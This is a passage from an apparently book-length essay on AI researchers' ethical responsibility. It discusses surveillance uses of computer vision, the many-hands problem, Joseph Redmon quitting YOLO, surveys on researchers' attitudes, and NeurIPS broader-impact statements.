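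Ignorance also stops being an excuse once a researcher learns how her work is being used. The inventor of the algorithm behind the bail score may have had no idea when she published it that a court would use it, but she knows once she has read about it in the news. She cannot withdraw the algorithm, but if the court is relying on her benchmark results for something they never measured, she can tell the court and say so in her next paper.

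### Is a general-purpose method different?

The inventor can offer a better defence than ignorance by arguing that her method helps everyone. She cannot make predictions more accurate for hospitals without also making them more accurate for jails. If people mostly use better predictions for good, the method probably does more good than harm, and withholding it would hurt patients while only inconveniencing a few courts.

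This defence depends on how people use the research, which several groups have investigated in computer vision. *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology*, published in *Nature* in 2025 by Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues, covers more than 19,000 papers from the CVPR conference between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cited them. The number of papers that fed into surveillance patents rose fivefold from the 1990s to the 2010s, according to Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*, which carries the journal's press release. The team also read a random subset of 100 papers and patents closely, and found that 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about people. These data included faces and limbs, people shopping or gathering in groups, and the homes, streets and offices they use.

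Birhane told Trinity College Dublin, her university, that people generally assume only a small part of computer vision is harmful, but the team had found "pervasive and normalised surveillance". In an earlier study, *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*, Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham (2022) used a language model to identify the tasks in about 260,000 computer vision papers from 2015 to 2019. They estimated that 5.5% of the papers dealt with surveillance, which is much closer to the general assumption.

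| | Kalluri and colleagues | Acharya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Over 19,000, from one leading conference | About 260,000, in English, from many venues |
| Years | 1990–2020 | 2015–2019 |
| What they looked for | Data about people and the places they use; surveillance patents citing the papers | Six tasks, such as face recognition and crowd counting |
| Main result | 90% of papers in a close reading extracted data about people | 5.5% of papers dealt with surveillance |

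These figures are compatible because they measure different things. Data about people can be used for surveillance, but they can also help a car avoid a pedestrian, so 90% overestimates how much research is for spying. The 5.5% is probably too low. Acharya and colleagues call their count conservative, and they deliberately left out tasks with many uses, such as cleaning up grainy pictures, which improves both wedding photos and security footage. Roughly half of the papers from 2019 involved common general-purpose tasks, and among the common tasks with a specific application, surveillance of people was the largest group.

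The fivefold rise also needs careful interpretation, because it is a rise in the number of papers, and computer vision conferences grew enormously over the same decades. A patent that cites a paper doesn't prove that anyone built the invention or that the inventors needed the paper. It does show that somebody at least found the research and saw a commercial use for it, which makes it hard to maintain that only academics use academic papers.

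The studies also give a reason to be suspicious when a method is called "general". Kalluri and colleagues found that papers often call people "objects". A method for "object detection" sounds as if it were for chairs and traffic cones, even when researchers designed it for pedestrians or tested it on them. Myra Cheng, a member of the team, told 404 Media, in *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, that this makes it easier to separate a method from its consequences for people. Researchers can check their own work for this by seeing whether the test data includes people. The inventor's algorithm predicts from any table of records, and nothing in it refers to defendants. By contrast, "person re-identification", the task of recognising the same person in footage from different times or places, has people in its name. Acharya and colleagues counted about 150 papers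 on it in 2015 and almost 600 in 2019.

*Speech in the Panaudikon*, by Rudykh, Bell and Talat, examines the relationship between speech processing research and surveillance, a version of the problem Weizenbaum raised fifty years earlier. AAAI (2026) published it in the proceedings of its conference on AI, ethics and society. The title adapts "panopticon", a prison designed so that a guard can watch any inmate at any time, to surveillance by listening.

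### Many hands

The inventor's paper contributed to the man's jailing only through other people: the group that built the dataset, the developer, the company's sales staff, the county officials who signed the contract, and the judge. Each can truthfully say that the others did more. In 1980, the political scientist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them responsible.

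Blame can't be divided in proportion to the work, with a fiftieth of the responsibility going to someone who contributed a fiftieth of the work. Suppose, for example, that a police force will buy a face-matching system once it is wrong less than 0.1% of the time. The best system is wrong 1% of the time, and each new paper removes a fifth of the remaining errors. After ten papers the error rate is 1% × 0.8¹⁰, or 0.107%, which is still too high. The eleventh paper lowers it to 0.086%, and the police buy the system.

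The eleventh author did no more than the other ten. But each of the eleven could have prevented the sale, at least for a time, because any ten of the papers leave the rate at 0.107%, which is too high for the police to buy. A twelfth paper would bring the rate to 0.069%. The police would then still buy if any one author dropped out, so each author could correctly say that their own paper made no difference, even though together they produced the system. If people were responsible only when their own paper made the difference, the twelfth paper would clear everyone, including the eleven who were responsible before it.

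Jackson and Scott describe something similar in research on image generation. The paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, an early method for making realistic pictures, did not mention effects on society. A later paper on a method called latent diffusion mentioned the sexual abuse of women through fake images, but said it was "not clear" how much the new method added to the problem. Early authors can say the harm is still hypothetical and later authors can say it has already happened, so no author has to deal with it.

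Researchers can also be closer to the uses of their work than they think. In *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, Garcia and Katirai (2026) listed 469 technology companies and research institutes that had sponsored the three main computer vision conferences between 2004 and 2024. They searched the sponsors' websites, the news and six databases of arms and surveillance companies, and found that 44% of the sponsors had documented ties to military or surveillance work. About 30% of those sponsors did not disclose the ties publicly. Sponsors recruit and show their products at these conferences, so authors may meet the people who will use their work.

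This figure describes companies rather than papers. A large company may sponsor a conference because of its photo software and sell an army something unrelated. Garcia and Katirai also adopt a definition of surveillance that treats it as inherently harmful, and their second case study concerns military funding for clearing landmines, which few people would want to stop. Still, the figure weakens the idea that many strangers stand between researchers and the battlefield.

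### Does the duty fall on those who deploy?

In June 2020 an AI model called PULSE started a public argument about whether the duty belongs to researchers at all. Researchers at Duke University had built PULSE to turn a blurry picture of a face into a sharp one. It searches the faces that another model, StyleGAN, can generate for one that would look like the blurry picture if shrunk, so the sharp face is invented. When someone ran the published code on a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, it produced a white man's face.

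Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, explained on Twitter that the model made everyone look white because its training pictures were mostly of white people. He wrote that the same system would make everyone look African if it learned from pictures taken in Senegal. When someone asked whether researchers should choose their data more carefully, he answered, "Not so much ML researchers but ML engineers." He thought bias had far worse consequences in a product than in an academic paper.

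Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, replied that she was tired of this framing. "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias," she wrote, and she asked LeCun to listen to the scholars who had explained this before. Much of the later exchange was about tone and who was obliged to read whose work. LeCun announced within days that he was leaving Twitter, but he later returned.

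LeCun was partly right on the narrow technical point. The training pictures mattered, but the method may have mattered too. Suppose that 70% of the faces StyleGAN can make are white, and that a blurry picture fits faces of every colour equally well. A method that picks a matching face at random will return a white face 70% of the time. A method that always picks the most common kind will return a white face every time, which amplifies the imbalance in the data. PULSE was more complicated than either method, but an engineer who only swapped the dataset could have ended up with the same problem in reverse, as LeCun's own example of Senegal suggests.

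His claim about responsibility deserves a more serious answer. A research prototype that does badly on some faces may embarrass its authors, while the same fault in a police system may put someone in jail. Unlike researchers, the people who deploy a system know where it will run, can test it on the people it will affect, and can switch it off. If researchers had to make every experiment safe for every use, they could hardly publish a rough idea for others to improve.

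However, engineers learn what a model can do largely from the researchers who made it. If the paper on PULSE shows only its successes on white faces, a company may not learn about its failures on other faces until customers find them. The Duke team later added a discussion of the bias to its paper, along with a model card, a short document describing a model's intended uses and limits. This took some effort but did not require the team to foresee any particular product. The team had also done some of the deploying itself, because it had put the code online, where anyone could run PULSE on the day of publication without a company building a product from it.

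Gebru's objection also concerns which tasks researchers choose, not only who should fix the data. In 2020, a group she belonged to argued that facial recognition research can make a task seem normal even when a system with 100% accuracy would harm some communities. Engineers cannot fix that problem afterwards, because it comes from the task itself.

Leaving the matter to deployers works best when somebody can hold them to account. An appeal court or a state legislature could do this for the bail score, but for other uses there may be nobody. Garcia and Katirai point out that the European Union's AI Act exempts military applications, so armies may use techniques such as emotion recognition in ways that the law forbids for civilians. It is reasonable for a researcher to say that regulators should deal with a danger, but that is not a reason to expect that they will.

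### "If I don't, someone else will"

A researcher who accepts all these replies may still make the replaceability argument, that if they refused the work they would lose their job and change little else. Weizenbaum dismissed this, calling the belief that technology is inevitable "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience". But the argument can be true even if people find it soothing, and whether it is true depends partly on arithmetic.

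Suppose the bail score would needlessly jail 100 people a year for ten years, until something better replaces it. If the developer refuses to build it, there is a 95% chance that a competitor will sell a similar score six months later, and a 5% chance that nobody will. Refusing spares 50 people in the first case and 1,000 in the second, for an average of 0.95 × 50 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 97.5 people. So a developer with a 95% chance of being replaced can still prevent nearly a year's worth of harm by refusing, and more than half of that comes from the small chance that nobody steps in.

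The sum changes if the competitor is careless. If its score needlessly jails 110 people a year, it will jail 95 more over nine and a half years than the developer's would have. Multiplied by the 95% chance that this happens, that is about 90 people, and the refusal now spares only seven. If the competitor's score jails 120 a year, the developer would do better to stay and build the thing properly. (This counts only the harm. If the score also does some good, refusing delays that too.)

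People who stay in their jobs to prevent something worse should be suspicious of this reasoning, because it always justifies staying. Weizenbaum told a story about scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing in Vietnam. According to lecture notes from the University of St Andrews, they thought that opposing the bombing on moral grounds was not enough, so they suggested the widespread use of landmines as an alternative.

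How much a refusal achieves depends mostly on who else could do the work and how soon. The inventor is easy to replace because dozens of groups compete on the same benchmarks. If she abandons a slight improvement, another group will probably publish something similar within months. The group that built the dataset is much harder to replace, because it spent years gathering the records and may be the only one that has them. If it doesn't share them, the developer may have to wait a long time or pay for a new collection. Those closest to the court are not always the hardest to replace. The company that sells the score is closest, but if it has five competitors, its refusal alone may change little.

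Refusals can also add up. If one roboticist turns down police money, someone else can take the work, but if most roboticists do, police forces will have to pay more and accept less experienced people. Jackson and Scott describe a campaign called "No Justice, No Robots", which began in 2020 and led more than 100 roboticists to pledge not to work with police or immigration agencies. They rightly take it as a sign that researchers are interested in collective action, but it isn't evidence that police forces got fewer robots, and those who signed are a small share of the field.

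A public refusal may influence people who would never sign a pledge. Students learn that someone they admire thinks the work is wrong, and colleagues have an excuse to raise the subject. Staff who left AI companies in protest have often hoped for this effect. Because it is nearly impossible to measure, it can be used to justify almost any refusal. It also depends on people knowing about the refusal, so someone who drops a project without telling anyone achieves only whatever delay that causes.

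These calculations don't settle whether the work is wrong. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, a chemist who needs a job and is offered one in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons, which he hates. If he declines, someone much keener on the work will take the job. Counting consequences suggests that George should accept. Williams thought this reasoning left out George's special responsibility for what he does himself, which differs from his responsibility for what others do when he declines. People who care only about outcomes will find this self-indulgent, but hardly anyone excuses a theft on the grounds that another thief would have taken the same thing.

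Supporters of this argument seldom mention that it also applies to good work. If the inventor deserves no blame for the jail's use of her algorithm because someone else would have published it, then she deserves no credit for the hospital's use of it either, and she can't claim that credit in her grant application.

### Joseph Redmon stops

Joseph Redmon created YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), one of the most widely used programs for finding things in pictures. It can draw a labeled box around a dog, a bicycle or a person. Earlier systems typically examined many separate regions of a picture one after another. YOLO predicts all the boxes and labels in a single pass of the whole picture through a neural network, which makes it fast enough for live video.

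In 2018 Redmon and his adviser Ali Farhadi released a third version in *YOLOv3: An Incremental Improvement*, a report full of jokes. Near the end they ask what people will do with these detectors now that they have them. They write that many of the researchers work at Google and Facebook, and add sarcastically that such companies would never harvest anyone's personal information. The other big funder, they say, is the military. A footnote discloses the author's own funding from Google and the Office of Naval Research. Redmon hoped that most people were using computer vision for pleasant things, like counting zebras in a national park. But he wrote that researchers have a responsibility "to at least consider the harm our work might be doing" and to look for ways to reduce it.

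In February 2020, in a Twitter discussion of the new NeurIPS impact statements, Redmon said he had stopped doing computer vision research. He had loved the work, but "the military applications and privacy concerns eventually became impossible to ignore". He added that for most of graduate school he had believed that science was apolitical and that research was good whatever its subject.

Two months later other researchers released YOLOv4, and several groups followed with more versions. This looks like clear evidence that Redmon was replaceable. The code was already public, and a YOLOv4 co-author had been maintaining his own version of it for years. At most, Redmon's absence may have slowed the series a little, since two years passed between the third version and the fourth, but rival detectors improved in the meantime, so nobody who wanted to track people on video had to wait for him.

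His refusal had a better chance of affecting what researchers think. Few people who give up a line of research are famous for it, and he announced his decision just as the field was arguing about whether authors should have to discuss harm. It gave those who thought they should a well-known example of someone who had examined his own work and acted on what he found. It is unknown whether his decision led anyone else to stop. Regardless of what others did, he was no longer spending his days improving a tool whose uses he objected to.

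Redmon later returned to computer vision for environmental uses, similar to counting zebras. This suggests that he had objected to how people used the technology, not to the technology itself. His new work could still be misused, because a model that finds a herd of animals from the air may need little retraining to find a group of refugees. But he can choose the training data and his partners at the start of a project, which gives him more control than he had over YOLO once anyone could download it.

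## How much weight do AI researchers give to ethics in practice?

Few researchers stop their work over ethical concerns, as Joseph Redmon did. Most of those who share his worries carry on, and outsiders can't easily tell whether they thought about stopping and decided against it or never considered it. Surveys and interviews give some idea of what researchers believe, but their papers reflect what they expect reviewers to like, which is rather different.

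### What researchers tell surveys

The largest survey comes from University College London (UCL). For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) listed 165,226 people who had posted AI papers online since 2020, emailed 99,516 of them in summer 2024, and analysed 4,260 responses. About 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and 81% were men.

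Two thirds of respondents agreed that the creators of AI systems should be "held responsible" for their systems' effects. This surprised the researchers, because people who develop a technology have often left responsibility for its effects to its users.

The figure is less reliable than the size of the sample suggests. The team gives a response rate of 7.6%, but that includes everyone who started the survey. Only 5.3% finished it, and the analysed responses come to 4.3% of the invitations. People who care about responsibility are probably more likely to answer questions about it. If 1,000 researchers were split evenly on the statement, and 8% of those who agreed replied but only 4% of the rest did, the survey would get 40 responses from the first group and 20 from the second. Two thirds of respondents would then agree, compared with half of all the researchers. O'Donovan and colleagues accept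 that their survey probably has some bias of this kind.

The statement also doesn't specify who counts as the creator of an AI system. The developer of the bail score plainly does, but the inventor of the training algorithm could agree with the statement and assume it referred to the developer. It doesn't specify what being "held responsible" involves either, which could be anything from facing a lawsuit to having to add a paragraph at the end of a paper.

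The team also asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Nearly a quarter of the answers were about malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, all things that users do. Only 3% were about developers or users avoiding responsibility, and 4.5% were about bias, which 8% of women and 4% of men mentioned. O'Donovan and colleagues see some evidence of a "division of moral labour", in which scientists are responsible for the research and society for its uses. This is close to the atomist view, and it is in some tension with the finding that two thirds want creators held responsible.

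Respondents were more demanding about training data. Only a quarter thought AI companies should be free to train models on any publicly available text or images. About 47% of the academics and 43% of those in industry wanted companies to get explicit permission from the material's creators. This is one of the few questions on which researchers favoured something that would clearly hinder AI development, although companies would bear most of the burden.

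*Visions, values, voices* (2025), the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's first report on the survey, adds that researchers want AI to reflect human values but pay no attention to social science research. They also want the public involved after the main choices about the research have been made, rather than before.

Surveys rarely make people choose between ethics and something else they want. O'Donovan and colleagues cite another survey, of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 77% prioritized designing systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" over directly pursuing artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as capable as people at all kinds of tasks. Hardly anyone would favor an unacceptable profile, so it would be more informative to ask researchers whether they would delay a paper by six months to check who it might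 hurt.

### Two hours on a statement

In 2020, NeurIPS first required authors to write about the broader impact of their work. Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed 50 researchers about the requirement, 37 of whom had submitted a paper. The great majority of those 37 spent less than two hours on the statement, and 31 wrote it without help from anyone but their co-authors. Almost half said it was not challenging.

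Among those who did find it hard, some theorists thought their work was so far from any application that they could only speculate, while other respondents did not feel qualified. Some considered the requirement a "bureaucratic constraint" and did not take it seriously, and one wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." But some respondents valued the exercise because it made them think. Respondents rejected "broader impact" as the right way to frame the requirement by 56% to 44%, and theorists split about as evenly as everyone else.

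The authors had little reason to put more time into their statements instead of running another experiment. More than three quarters believed that the statements played no part in decisions on their papers, and almost 90% thought it was unclear how reviewers would judge the statements. Most of those who had spent less than an hour on them still got their papers accepted.

Two hours is sometimes enough. Someone who has proved a theorem about gradient descent may have nothing more to say after ten minutes. Abuhamad and Rheault recruited respondents through mailing lists, Slack channels and social media, so their percentages can't be taken to represent everyone behind that year's more than 9,000 submissions. The survey is better evidence of the kinds of reaction people had than of how common each one was.

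### "That's important, but"

For *That's important, but*, Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 computer science researchers at ten North American universities about "unintended consequences", which here includes effects that researchers could foresee but did not want. Nine of the researchers worked mainly in AI or related areas, and all 20 did applied work that had led, or could lead, to systems for the general public.

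All 20 said that researchers should consider such consequences, and 18 had seen their own work produce some. Yet Do and colleagues report that none considered them proactively. Ten said they did not spend enough time thinking about them, and four said they spent none. They thought about consequences when a grant application, an ethics board or a conference required it, or after something had gone wrong. One researcher changed her topic after reading Reddit comments about a video of her project. Another put a prototype online expecting few people to try it, received more than a million inputs meant to make it fail, and spent nights fixing it.

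AI researchers probably give ethics a little weight in practice. One PhD student recalled that his adviser had turned down an idea at the outset because it could have harmful uses. But none of the 20 researchers had a routine for raising ethical concerns. Whether anyone raised one depended on who happened to be at the lab meeting and whether they felt like speaking up.

Do and colleagues found four beliefs that let researchers set the matter aside:

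- Someone else will deal with it, such as policy-makers or whoever uses the research. One interviewee had worked on a computer vision project that made it "easier for the NSA" to spy on people, and had come to terms with it because "that is kind of why they were funding us".
- The institutional review board will catch it. This is simply a mistake, because the federal rule that governs American boards keeps them from considering effects on society at large.
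- The research is meant to do good, so it is unlikely to do harm. The rescue drones that can also find people in hiding show what is wrong with this.
- The work is too obscure for anyone to misuse. A language researcher thought that people who wanted to mass-produce fake news "probably wouldn't even have used our model".

The belief about obscurity is the most reasonable of these, since most research prototypes do go unnoticed. But many interviewees held it, and none could say when their work would become important enough to need a closer look. A researcher who waits for a clear sign may not get one until the press reports on the work.

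The interviewees also said that they did not know how to take ethics into account. None had used existing tools such as Envisioning Cards, a deck of prompts about the people a design might affect. Students relied on their more experienced advisers, while several professors believed that students were well prepared because most now take ethics courses. A project can easily start with each assuming that the other has checked for ethical problems.

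Pressure to publish was another factor. A student said he dealt with technical and theoretical hurdles first, and consequences were "never one of those hurdles". A professor of human-computer interaction complained that AI researchers can start a project and have a paper written within three months. Two interviewees discovered harmful effects after publication and wanted to warn readers, but found they could not revise their papers without retracting them or adding much new research. Publishers could fix that problem without changing anyone's views on ethics.

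Twenty interviews can't show how common any of this is. But people who volunteer to talk about ethics for half an hour or more probably care about it more than their colleagues do, and they have reason to make themselves look good. If even they admit to doing little, their colleagues probably do little too.

### What influential papers praise

Researchers under pressure to publish might still discuss harm if successful papers did. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021), Abeba Birhane, Pratyusha Kalluri and four colleagues checked whether such papers do, using the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They chose famous papers because other researchers imitate them.

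The team read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper and labelled more than 3,500 sentences by hand. A sentence counted as expressing a value if it presented some property as desirable in machine learning research. For example, a sentence saying that "our model significantly outperforms" an earlier one expresses the value of performance. The researchers started with a list of ethical principles and user rights, to avoid overlooking these, and added other values as they found them, ending up with 59 in total. They also graded how well each paper connected its work to a need in society and noted whether it mentioned possible harm.

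| What the papers contained | Share of the 100 papers |
|---|---|
| Praise for performance | 96% |
| Praise for generalization (working on new data or tasks) | 89% |
| Praise for efficiency | 84% |
| Praise for novelty | 77% |
| Any mention of a need in society | 32% |
| A rigorous case that the work serves that need | 4% |
| Any mention of possible harm | 2% |
| Any mention of justice, autonomy or respect for persons | 0% |

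Two papers mentioned harm, and only one of them discussed it. The papers that did not mention harm included some on identifying people in images and some on swapping faces in video.

Birhane and colleagues also noticed that authors consistently measured performance as average correctness, weighting every case equally, and never discussed that choice. The developer of the bail score makes the same choice by maximising accuracy. A developer who had learned from these 100 papers might not realise that there were alternatives.

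The team also argues that the field's favourite values concentrate power. Its best example is efficiency. Of the papers that praised it, only 15% valued needing few resources, and many of the others presented it as a way to build something bigger. This shows what the inventors of these methods hoped for, but a student with one old laptop can also use a more efficient algorithm. A claim about who gains power therefore needs evidence about what people did with the methods. The count of papers that mention harm doesn't need such evidence, because anyone can check it by reading the papers.

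It is less clear that the field rewards silence about harm, because Birhane and colleagues did not code a comparison group. If 2% of all the papers at these conferences mentioned harm, the famous papers would be no different from the rest, and a paragraph on misuse would not have reduced an author's citations. If 10% of the others mentioned it, that would suggest a penalty, or perhaps only that people who write about harm work on less popular topics. The results support the weaker claim that authors could become very influential without mentioning harm, which still explains why so few did so.

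Their sample also ends in 2019, just before NeurIPS began to require impact statements. Jiang, August and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, used word lists to look for ten values in 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. In AI fields such as computer vision, authors stressed performance, generalizability and novelty. So these priorities are not limited to 100 famous papers, though word lists miss subtle phrasing and researchers are unlikely to mention risks in an abstract. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025) concludes that measures such as the impact statements have raised awareness, but that social considerations are still far from being a real part of AI research.

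Authors may also be wrong about what their colleagues want. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked researchers in natural language processing for their own opinions and their guesses about everyone else's. Respondents greatly overestimated how useful the field considered benchmarks. An author might therefore spend months trying to set a benchmark record to please reviewers who care about it less than she thinks. Some authors may also cut a paragraph on misuse that their reviewers would have welcomed.

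### Does a technical paper need a social purpose?

Many researchers would see nothing wrong in the table above. Conference papers are short, and their readers are specialists who already know why a faster training method is useful. An author who has to add a social purpose will probably add a bad one, and many robotics papers already make doubtful claims that their robots are for search and rescue. On this view, the 68 papers that mentioned no need in society gave an accurate account of their purpose.

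The NeurIPS guidelines, reproduced in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), say that many papers are expected to be foundational and not tied to particular applications, but ask authors to point out any "direct path" to a harmful application. That paper answers that its authors did not believe their work had direct societal impacts. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) answers that its authors know of no direct path to any specific impact, good or bad, beyond the general effects of progress in learning theory. The paper is theoretical and was tested on standard sets of small pictures, so it is hard to see what else it could usefully have said.

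This defence works for theory, but the 100 papers weren't all theory, and it does not explain why they left out harms so much more often than benefits. If lack of space were the reason, both should have been missing at about the same rate. Instead, 32 papers mentioned a need in society and two mentioned possible harm. More than half of those 32 did not explain how the work would meet the need, so they had room for a loose, positive remark about society. A paper on swapping faces in video has a direct path to harm that takes one sentence to describe.

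General-purpose methods are harder to judge. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) states that its method could speed up the development of neural networks and so "shares the many risks of advancing AI", but that none of these risks is specific to this work. The statement is candid and probably true, but it also applies to almost every other paper that makes neural networks a little better, which raises the problem of many hands again.

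One good paper about the risks of faster progress would be more valuable than the same sentence repeated at the end of many other papers. But writing it would probably hurt a researcher's career somewhat, because people in the field mostly praise performance.

### Why the people disappear from the data

Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa (2026), three graduate students, describe in *Abstracted Away* what happened when they tried to do critical work of this kind. They trace the trouble to abstraction, the habit of leaving out some details to concentrate on others. Programmers can't work without abstraction, and the students object only when researchers leave out details that matter for the purpose at hand. They think AI researchers learn to do this early.

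Their clearest example is an assignment in an introductory data science course. Students had to predict insurance risk from medical records after deleting the people whose data were too far from the norm. The three realised that they belonged to the groups they were deleting. The assignment included a question about what might happen to such people if the model worked badly for them, but an automatic grader was checking the results, so students continued with the "cleaned" data whatever they had answered.

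Cleaning data is often right. If a defendant's file gives his age as 210, the age is a typing error, and a model will do better without that record. But suppose the developer of the bail score removes 50 of 1,000 past defendants because their histories are unusual, and the model is then right about 836 of the remaining 950. The company can advertise an accuracy of 88%, but the court has to handle unusual defendants too. If the model is right about only 25 of those 50, no better than a coin toss, the court will get 861 correct decisions out of 1,000, or about 86%.

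Raman and colleagues name two conditions that keep this habit going. One is "legitimacy", the field's sense of who counts as a real AI researcher. When the three asked senior researchers how to pursue their concerns, some warned them against becoming "the ethics person", whose technical skills nobody would notice. The other is "busyness". Heavy projects and tight deadlines made it surprisingly easy for the three to put their worries aside for later, as Do's interviewees did.

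Under these conditions, they argue, AI communities detach work from its setting in four ways:

- Testimony abstraction takes away some people's standing to contribute, for example by treating a critic as naive or not technical enough.
- Purpose abstraction lets the method drift away from the goal, as when a lesson in ethics changes nothing about the exercise.
- Position abstraction removes differences in power and circumstances, so that everyone in the data looks interchangeable.
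- Affect abstraction is the emotional distance that researchers keep from their work so that they can tolerate the harm it does.

The evidence for all this is the authors' own experience. They used collaborative autoethnography, in which researchers study their own lives as a group. Over six months they recorded 16 hours of discussion among themselves, looked for themes, and wrote up three episodes in a shared voice. The same three people lived through the events, chose which ones to report and interpreted them. The professor who set the assignment might remember it differently, and readers can't tell from the shared voice which author experienced what. The authors present the causal links in their scheme as proposals and say the scheme describes their own experiences.

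Their third episode shows the limits of the method. It describes a reading group, based at Stanford's school of education, where people from several disciplines discussed a critical paper on AI. The discussion was unhurried, participants could question the paper's values, and the three felt at ease, which they contrast with their experience in computer science. But the participants had chosen to discuss that paper, nobody was grading them, and they had nothing to submit. A group of theorists might be just as relaxed under those conditions.

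Still, first-hand accounts can reveal things that a survey would miss. Anyone counting ethics courses would have counted the data science assignment as a success, since it included an ethics question and the students answered it. Several professors whom Do and colleagues interviewed relied on broadly similar lessons to prepare their students. An instructor who wanted a different result could keep the assignment and have the grader also score the model on the people deleted from the data.

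## What do AI conferences require of authors?

Conference organisers can reach far more researchers than any instructor, because they decide what a paper must contain. Much of the case for using that power to promote ethics comes from *It's Time to Do Something*, a March 2018 blog post that Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues reissued as a paper in 2021. They belonged to the Future of Computing Academy, a group of younger computer scientists within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society.

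### The 2018 proposal

Hecht and colleagues complained that computer scientists wrote almost entirely about the benefits of their research. They wanted peer reviewers to insist that papers and grant proposals "rigorously consider all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative".

In many fields, reviewers could apply the change to the next paper they reviewed, without a committee's approval, and cite the post as their reason. If authors left out a plausible harm, reviewers would reject the work for misrepresenting its effects. One example was a grant proposal for robots that care for old people at home. Its authors would probably promise lower costs and less tedious work, without mentioning that over a million Americans do this work for a living. Reviewers would reject the proposal until it properly addressed the job losses, with references.

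Hecht and colleagues would let a paper be published even if it was likely to do more harm than good, as long as its authors disclosed this. They hoped that most such authors would find a law or a further invention that could make the good outweigh the harm. They were stricter about grants, because taxpayers should not have to fund research that hurts them. They also thought that people who keep choosing harmful projects should find it hard to get a job or tenure, as plagiarists do.

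The last suggestion, that hiring committees penalise harmful research, fits badly with the rest of the proposal. Hecht and colleagues defended the proposal by arguing that authors and reviewers can agree on a list of harms without agreeing on whether the benefits outweigh them. To penalise harmful research, a hiring committee would have to decide whether its benefits outweigh its harms.

The word "reasonable" also needed a test, and the post suggested starting with any relevant harm that had received significant media coverage. This test is easy to apply but works only for harms that journalists already know about. It would cover the bail score, because newspapers have written about such scores for years. It might even apply to the inventor of the training algorithm. Hecht and colleagues asked researchers who work on data storage and graphics processors to discuss privacy, arguing that cheap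 storage encourages companies to keep everything they learn about their users.

In response to the objection that nobody can foresee how others will use a technology, they argued, much as Jackson and Scott did later, that authors who promise benefits are already making predictions, so the rule would only require them to predict harms too. This argument is weaker for machine learning as a whole. Most of the influential papers that Birhane and her team read promised no benefits to society, so leaving out harms did not make them one-sided.

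Gibney (2018) reported in *The ethics of computer science* that the proposal was controversial. Hecht told her that without such a rule, the field risked becoming like the oil and tobacco industries. He and his co-authors expected some boilerplate, but thought even that would be better than saying nothing.

### NeurIPS requires a statement

Two years later NeurIPS adopted a version of the idea. Ofer quoted the new call for papers in an online post, *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*. Authors had to write about the work's broader impact, including "its ethical aspects and future societal consequences", and cover both good and bad outcomes. NeurIPS could also reject a submission on ethical grounds, "regardless of scientific quality or contribution".

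Reviewers had to check whether the statement was adequate, but Prunkl and colleagues note that NeurIPS did not reject papers solely because of it. Researchers with very theoretical work could write that the requirement did not apply.

The NeurIPS policy nearly reversed the 2018 proposal by Hecht and colleagues, which would have let authors publish harmful work if they described the harm well. NeurIPS accepted poor descriptions but reserved the right to reject a paper because of the work itself. Authors therefore had a reason not to disclose worrying effects, since a frank paragraph might lead a reviewer to flag the paper.

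The program chairs appointed an ethics advisor and a pool of 22 ethics reviewers, according to Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on a theoretical computer science blog. Reviewers could flag a paper for concerns such as an undue risk of harm or a method that might increase unfair bias. The chairs sent the ethics reviewers only the flagged papers with strong technical reviews, presumably because they expected to reject the others anyway.

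### What Prunkl and colleagues expected

Prunkl and colleagues listed the good and bad effects that such a requirement might have, before anyone had much evidence of either. They hoped for four benefits:

- Anticipation. Researchers know the technical limits of their own work, so they may notice a danger early. Legislators usually lag years behind a new technology, and would have more time to respond.
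- Action. Once authors have named a problem, other researchers can look for a fix, and the public can put pressure on companies.
- Reflection. Authors who have had to think about harm may choose different projects later.
- Coordination. Thousands of statements would show where the field agrees about a danger and where it needs to argue further.

For instance, if the group behind the court dataset had written that an arrest is not the same as an offence, a county official might have read this before buying the score. That could happen only if officials or their advisers read the final sections of machine learning papers.

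The list of risks was longer. Statements might be uninformative, biased or too speculative. Researchers might resent writing them and turn against responsible research in general. Readers might feel safe because a statement mentioned no serious danger, when its author had missed one. The research community might split along political lines. Requiring statements might also give the impression that individual authors are the best judges of their own work, when reducing harm takes many people.

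Prunkl and colleagues also worried that the requirement would trivialise ethics. Predicting social effects takes training that few computer scientists have. They compared the requirement to asking ethicists whether a concept like fairness can be computed efficiently, a request most people would consider inappropriate.

Some of the causes they identified were easy to fix. NeurIPS had not said precisely what the statements were for, and there was no established way to write one. Timing was harder to fix, because conferences ask about ethics after the research is done, while ethics boards and funding bodies ask before it begins. By the deadline, the group with the court records has already collected them and paid workers to label them, so although it can still withhold the data, it has strong reasons to release it.

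Asking earlier isn't enough, however. Prunkl and colleagues describe an experiment in which a British funding council asked nanoscience researchers applying for grants to list their projects' risks. Few applicants mentioned effects on the environment, and none mentioned future effects on society. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, and some later said they had felt "out of their depth". Those who went further had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

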